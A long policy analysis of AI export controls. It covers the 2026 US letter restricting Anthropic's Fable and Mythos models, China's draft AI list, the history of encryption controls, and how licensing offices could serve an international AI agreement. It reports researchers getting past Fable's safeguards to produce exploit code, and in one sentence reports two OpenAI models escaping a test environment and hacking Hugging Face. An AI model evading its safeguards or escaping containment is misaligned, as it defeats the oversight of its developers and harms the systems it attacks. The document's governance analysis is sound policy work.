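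The government's case was weakest on access. The advisory opinions that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad also left the remote use of software uncontrolled, as long as the user did not receive the technology or source code behind it. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS had none. BIS's November rule on renting chips largely avoids the problem by applying the license requirement to the hardware.

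The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If access lets a competitor rebuild part of the model, it starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. The comparison seems sound, and it makes the letter hard to defend under the existing text, at least for users inside the United States.

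BIS could instead have used entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary list entry with published technical limits, so that every developer would have known what was controlled. Neither option would have settled whether access counts as an export. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question.

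### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. He said this was because "is informed" letters do not require the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, an application to sell one glass-lined vessel to Vietnam would normally go to all three. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

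The concern began after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the method, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", but would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

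Anthropic described the evidence differently, saying on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

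These results need some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute. But outsiders could test the other models, and the Commerce Department published no evidence to the contrary. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though they may have reached that view only after the letter. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had seen the findings and thought the Amazon team was asking what "normal defenders would ask AI". As with the intrusion software entry, officials were trying to restrict techniques that attackers use but that defenders also use every day.

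There is a case for the letter beyond those particular flaws. Only Fable's safeguards kept its public users from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Somebody had got past one of the safeguards within three days of the launch, and officials could reasonably worry that there were other ways past them. That might have justified a short pause while CAISI tested the model, but it does not explain why the letter gave no reasons, or why officials left alone other models that could do the same things.

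On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had compared Fable with other models, including open ones, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

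### How the controls ended

In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that an annex to the letter named the approved organizations. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter did not exempt anyone from the controls on Fable, which stayed offline for all users. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable available again on July 1.

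Lutnick attached conditions. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives customers no protection.

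BIS does not seem to have decided any license applications during the episode. The license requirement mainly got Anthropic to negotiate, and the negotiations produced safety commitments that have little to do with exports. The episode is therefore good evidence that export control law can, within hours, stop an American company from offering a model, but it provides almost no evidence about how well licensing officers would judge one.

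The letter also changed how other companies behaved. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and the order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government reportedly approved a wider launch in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the order's procedure.

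The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress makes this argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank opposes the administration, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that an unpublished standard allows officials to reward friends and punish enemies. People were bound to suspect this in Anthropic's case, because the company was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. Transformer's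 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the "worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and applies after a model is in use.

Export controls also do not cover some dangers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had exported either model to an adversary, and even a perfect system for licensing foreign users would not have prevented the attack.

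Another objection is that foreign customers who lose access to American models will turn to Chinese ones. Lawfare has published figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The share of its traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, and most of the rise probably had more to do with price than with export controls. But foreign customers do have alternatives, and the American government cannot withdraw them by sending a letter.

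### China's draft list

China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would remain unrestricted. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

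The draft already has some effect. Until a final list comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Officials therefore learn what companies are sending abroad before they have to decide what to refuse. BIS never got this information about model weights under entry 4E091.

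| Transfer | United States, late 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights go to a company abroad | No list entry, but a letter or catch-all control can require a license | License for listed technology |
| A developer publishes new weights | Exempt | Simplified licensing for listed technology |
| Foreigners use a model through a website or programming interface | Not an export in BIS's older opinions, but an export in the June letter | Not covered |

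The two governments have taken nearly opposite approaches. The American letter restricted foreigners' access to a model whose weights stayed in the United States, while American law does not restrict publishing weights. The Chinese draft does not limit access, but it would apparently give officials a say before a company publishes a restricted model. Each approach suits the country's industry, since the leading American companies sell access to their models and many Chinese companies publish their weights.

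China's line is easier for a licensing officer to apply, because installing a model on a server in Singapore is a distinct event with an identifiable recipient. It offers less protection against misuse, since a foreign user could still ask a hosted model for help with a cyberattack. A simplified license for publication would need a careful review the first time, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

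### What happened to encryption controls

Governments have tried to license freely spreading software before. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. Companies could sell weak versions abroad fairly easily, so the browser company Netscape offered Americans 128-bit keys and foreigners 40-bit keys. There are only about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher with access to about 120 workstations and a few larger computers tried enough of them to break a Netscape message in eight days.

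Strong encryption was spreading despite US export controls. An American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program legally. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

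A federal appeals panel added pressure in May 1999 when it ruled that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government gave way on most points. Companies could then export strong encryption to most customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for published code that uses standard encryption methods.

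The controls had been of some use to the government. For most of the 1990s, ordinary users outside the United States had browsers with weak encryption, because large companies obeyed the law and most people kept the default settings. Determined users could get around the controls throughout this period. The weak encryption also remained in software after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers, including those of Americans, to use the old export-grade keys.

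Published weights spread in the same way as PGP, and licensing them after publication would probably fail for the same reasons. A licensing office could supervise the first transfer of unpublished weights much as it supervises the sale of a rare machine tool, because few companies hold such weights and nobody can rebuild a leading AI model without enormous amounts of computing, whereas a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook. The encryption dispute offers no real precedent for hosted access, because Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP. A company can withdraw hosted access quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable in an evening.

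## Deciding which duties of an AI agreement these offices could take on

No international AI agreement gives licensing offices any duties yet, but researchers have proposed several in enough detail to compare with the offices' present work. Two of these proposals give export control agencies a specific role. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt any AI training that uses more than an agreed amount of computing. Most of its eight authors are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

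In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give export controls a narrower aim, mainly keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. A licensing office would find these controls easier to administer, because it routinely refuses to supply terrorist groups but has never had to tell its own country's leading AI company to stop training a model.

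### What the proposals would have states do

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international council for chip exports under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The council would set technical thresholds, maintain the control list and classify buyers. National export control agencies would decide each application based on the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity, and could limit how many chips a buyer may purchase. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the Wassenaar Arrangement as their model, although Wassenaar has never set quotas for buyers.

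Hendrycks and colleagues propose building on BIS's licensing system. A seller's application would name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the application if they reported every later resale or move. Officials would also confirm that chips declared obsolete were out of use, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

Other duties would apply inside a country. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers report their production and sales to a global registry. Each advanced chip would carry a cryptographic identifier from the factory, and a central database would record its owner, location and declared use. Governments would also set production quotas for chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs.

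Proposals for limiting training include "offline licensing", under which a chip would stop or slow sharply after a set number of operations until an authority renewed its license. Cloud companies would also have to verify the identity and plans of customers who wanted large amounts of computing.

The same proposal would have chips encrypt model weights during training, so that nobody could release a model without a key from an oversight body. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They consider it implausible that companies could keep weights from a rival superpower's spies, so they aim only to protect them from terrorists and insiders.

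The proposed ban on publishing virologist-level models cannot work unless someone tests models for that level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broader tests of ability to lower the computing threshold as algorithms improve. They would not rely on tests of dangerous abilities to trigger a pause, because those tests can miss unknown dangers.

They also call for routine audits of large data centers and for challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a surprise visit to another's facility. The duty to report serious incidents comes mostly from domestic legislation, such as the EU's AI Act and the bills now before the US Congress.

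### Four tests for each duty

An office can carry out a duty only if it has the legal power, the information, staff who understand the subject, and a reason to refuse its own country's firms. A domestic seller whose export is blocked loses one sale and can look for another customer, but a domestic company whose training run is blocked may lose its main product.

The table applies these tests to a licensing office in a large supplier country. It is based mainly on BIS and on American law as of late 2026.

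| Duty | Legal power | Information | Technical skill | Reason to refuse domestic firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing chip exports | Yes | Good on chips, poor on hidden owners | Yes | Mixed, because security competes with sales | Suitable |
| Registering chips at home | No general power | Exports only | Yes | Barely needed, since registration blocks no sale | Suitable with a new law |
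| Licensing large training runs | No | Only what companies report | Little | Weak | Unsuitable |
| Controlling weights | Over transfers abroad, not over publication | The company's own records | Some | Mixed | Suitable for transfers abroad |
| Testing models for danger | No | Requires access to the model | Very little | Weak | Unsuitable |
| Reporting incidents | No general power | Only if companies must report | Enough to pass reports on, not to assess them | Weak | Suitable for notifying other governments |
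| Admitting inspectors | For chemical and some nuclear sites | Requires a chip register | Yes, for organizing visits | Mixed | Suitable with a new law |

BIS already runs a small version of a chip register. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending these requirements to domestic data centers would require a new law, but BIS staff would need few new skills.

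With a register, officials could have compared Nvidia's count of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed with their own. Lawmakers suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings about the company in December 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his statement to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed.

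Licensing a training run is a much bigger step. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak would reach that ceiling in 29 days. BIS took about two months on average to decide an application in 2025, so a company would either leave its chips idle for that long or finish the run before BIS decided.

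The officer would also have little to check the application against. Ansari finds that the rules in the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on companies' own figures for computing use, with no independent way to verify them. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, under a defense production law rather than export law. BIS never finalized the rule, which would not have let it refuse anything.

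Offline licensing would move much of the work into the chips. If a million chips each needed a new license every month, the authority would issue 12 million a year, nearly 400 times the number of BIS applications in 2025. Software would have to renew almost all of them automatically, and officers would handle only the exceptions. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for automatic renewal in normal conditions. They think chipmakers could add a basic version of offline licensing through a firmware update within about a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

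The fourth test would be hardest to meet for production quotas. In Taiwan, trade officials would have to tell TSMC, the island's largest company, to make fewer of its most profitable products. Taiwan also cannot join most treaties, so an agreement would need a separate arrangement to cover the factories that matter most.

### What the offices could contribute

Licensing offices already have application forms, deadlines and ways to settle disagreements between departments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a chip licensing system built on this "familiar infrastructure" could start quickly. That is probably right for exports, because a new agency would need a year or more to hire staff and write its rules. But export procedures are designed around a single shipment that can wait for a decision. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the company can change its data or methods partway through,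 so someone would have to supervise it continuously.

The offices can also receive warnings about a buyer through classified channels, and a civilian AI regulator might never see those warnings. GAO found gaps in these channels even within the American government, and the channels between governments mostly connect allies. The United States would not put an intelligence report into a system that Chinese officials could read, so an agreement that included China would need a separate channel for less sensitive information.

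Links to customs services and foreign licensing offices would help most with chips, which have to be physically shipped across borders, and would help little with model weights. These links are also strongest between countries that already cooperate, while the most difficult conversations under an AI agreement would be between Washington and Beijing. BIS does have some experience dealing with Beijing from arranging end-use checks in China.

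The best argument for giving these offices a larger role is their experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Members must declare to the treaty's organization in The Hague any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain common industrial chemicals, and the organization can inspect larger producers. BIS collects these declarations from American companies and leads the teams that accompany the inspectors, and BAFA does similar work in Germany. Both offices therefore know how to prepare a company for a visit, protect its trade secrets and deal with an international inspectorate.

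The United States has limited such access. The 1998 law that carries out the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate had already insisted that samples from American sites be analyzed in the country. AI companies would surely ask for similar protection for their weights and training methods. If they got it, inspectors might be able to count a data center's chips but not learn what they were computing.

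### Objections to relying on them

The simplest objection is that export offices have power only over what leaves the country, while most of the dangerous activity takes place inside a few domestic companies. Legislatures can extend those powers, as Congress did for chemical plants. But an export office with authority over training and testing would need the same engineers and evaluators as a new regulator, so using the existing office would save little.

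Many licensing offices also have a conflict of interest, because they belong to ministries that want their country's companies to sell more. BIS's recent approvals of AI chip sales to China illustrate this. A government can reduce the conflict by requiring a security ministry's consent to each approval, or by sharing the office among several ministries, as Britain does. Creating a separate regulator does not necessarily remove the conflict. The three main AI bills in Congress would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under the same secretary who promotes American exports.

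Licensing offices keep applications confidential to protect companies, but members of an AI agreement would want proof that the others were refusing the applications they had promised to refuse. The agreement could require offices to report every approval to a treaty body without publishing it, much as nuclear suppliers do for exports to India. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has detailed rules for handling commercial secrets. Members would find such reporting harder to accept if the body's staff included citizens of a rival power.

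The objection that politicians can direct licensing decisions is the hardest to answer. The H200 approvals for China and the June letter to Anthropic are recent American examples. Published criteria, written reasons and independent appeals would make such interventions easier to see and challenge. But any agency that answers to a minister has the same weakness, and no procedure can stop a president who has decided to make a deal. Under a treaty, the deal would at least be a breach that other governments could protest.

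The last objection is that the regimes may not agree on an AI list, but licensing offices could apply one without them. China is outside Wassenaar, where Russia can block changes, and either country could block an AI list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Licensing officers, however, apply whatever list national law contains, whether or not a regime agreed to it, and China's commerce ministry has drafted its own AI list. The United States and China could adopt a common list without joining each other's groups.

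Governments would still need a way to update the control list. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model for this than the export control regimes. When its executive council recommends a technical change to the lists of chemicals, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference can still adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. Under this rule, one government could delay a new chip threshold but not veto it. Great powers dislike being outvoted, but the United States, China and Russia all accepted this arrangement when they joined the convention.

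Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded to guard its AI chips because neither China nor the United States gains if terrorists get them, just as Washington wants Russia to guard its nuclear material. This argument is plausible for keeping chips from terrorists, but much less convincing for a pause, which would require China to restrain its own companies.

### Other institutions that could do the work

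Congress is considering several alternatives. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had requirements that depended on the developer's size and included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations to examine the models.

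The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", a power far beyond any that licensing offices have.

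An international agreement to slow AI development would need roughly this kind of authority in every country with leading developers. The bill's main weakness is that, although the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator could expand testing faster by using outside verifiers, as the other two bills would, than by hiring government testers. But a developer that chooses its own verifier may choose a lenient one, so the regulator would still need enough experts to check the verifiers' work. Although Congress has not passed any of the bills, the White House's "SI Force", a task force on AI, has already told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

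Other proposals would give the work to departments other than Commerce. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop them (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A more radical plan would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Unlike Commerce, a separate department would not also have to promote exports, but it would take the longest to set up.

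A new law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Under existing law, by contrast, the June letter stopped Anthropic's own models within hours, though its legal basis was doubtful.

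The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 training operations or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Few of the leading developers are European, so the AI Office has less reason than an American agency to protect them. But the act exempts models used only for military or national security purposes, as well as research before a model reaches the market, and both exemptions could matter greatly to a treaty.

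AI security institutes have the technical expertise that licensing agencies lack, but not the agencies' legal powers. Ansari explains that the British institute has no legal mandate and tests models before release by agreement with their developers. A company is least likely to agree when the results could be embarrassing.

| Institution | Legal power | Information | Technical skill | Reason to refuse domestic firms |
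|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US regulator under the SAFE AI Act | Broad, but mostly after 18 months | Evaluators inside the companies | CAISI's testers | Safety is its task, but it answers to the commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | Over models sold in the EU, not over exports | Company documents and its own evaluations | Specialized in AI models | Fairly strong, since most leading developers are foreign |
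| British AI Security Institute | None | What developers agree to show | Strong | Free to criticize but unable to refuse |
| Licensing office | Over exports | License files and intelligence on buyers | Strong on goods, weak on models | Mixed |

### Dividing the duties

None of these institutions passes all four tests for every duty, which favors dividing the work. The licensing office would keep responsibility for exports of chips and weights, maintain the chip register and organize inspectors' visits. An AI regulator would license training runs, test models and investigate incidents. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since national offices such as BAFA license exports while the AI Office supervises models.

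Suppose an American company wanted to send the weights of a new model to a data center in Norway. The licensing office would examine who owned the data center, how well it protected its files and whether anyone might pass the weights on. The regulator would report what the model could do. The American rule that assumes a department consents if it hasn't responded within 30 days is reasonable for a pump, but it could let an untested model leave the country because the testers were busy. For weights, the office should have to wait for an answer, even if this slows honest companies down.

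Dividing the work also creates gaps. If the same company trained its model on rented chips in Malaysia, an American regulator with authority only over domestic data centers could not stop the training, and no weights would have left the United States. The rules would have to apply to the developer wherever it trained, as well as to every data center on a member's territory. The two agencies would also need to share one chip register, because separate records would soon stop matching.

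Domestic regulation might come before an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The paper suggests that the United States could start by limiting its own developers and then try to extend the limits internationally. It argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer ideas to steal. The limits would certainly set back American companies, but their effect on China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. If regulation happened in this order, licensing offices would have little to do until other countries joined and the limits needed protection at the border.

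### What each member would need

The minimum requirements depend on what a country has, but every member would need a law that covers exports, transit and brokering of the listed chips and model weights. It would also need an office that can answer another government's urgent question within a few days. At least two people should be able to classify a chip, in case one leaves.

| What the country has | Additional minimum |
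|---|---|
| Large data centers | Power to enter them, a chip register, and staff to check it and accompany foreign inspectors |
| Factories for advanced chips | Production records that inspectors can compare with shipments |
| Companies that train leading models | A regulator with its own testers and the power to stop a training run |

Inspections alone would not need many people. A country that inspected 20 large data centers twice a year, with each visit taking ten working days of staff time, would need 400 working days a year, or about two full-time employees. Few countries would need testers, who would be much harder to find because AI companies compete for the same people and pay more.

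Some members' offices would still fall short, and the consequences would depend on the duty. One weak office is manageable for chip controls, because the few countries that supply chips can ship fewer to that member or do more checks themselves. It is more serious for limits on training, since a single data center with 10,000 H100s could exceed the suggested ceiling in a month. If the duty is to protect model weights, a single leak could undo every other member's work.

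Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international money and technical help for countries with little regulatory capacity, and warn that chip tracking could become symbolic without credible checks. Training courses have led to new laws more often than to proven licensing skill, so help would probably work better if it paid for staff, such as a regional team of inspectors shared by several small states.

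Suppliers could also refuse to send large numbers of chips to any country that had not reached the minimum, much as nuclear suppliers demand international safeguards before they sell a reactor. This would give governments a strong reason to set up a licensing office, and it could be enforced as long as all the main suppliers took part. If China stayed outside the agreement, countries below the minimum could buy Chinese chips instead. The condition would also keep some poor countries from getting chips for hospitals or universities, so it should apply only to shipments large enough to matter for training AI models.

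Rich countries would not automatically qualify either. Avellar and Grunewald judge that BIS would still be short of resources for its present work even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in fiscal 2027. The United States has experienced export officers and some of the world's best model testers, but no law clearly allows any of them to stop a training run in the country.
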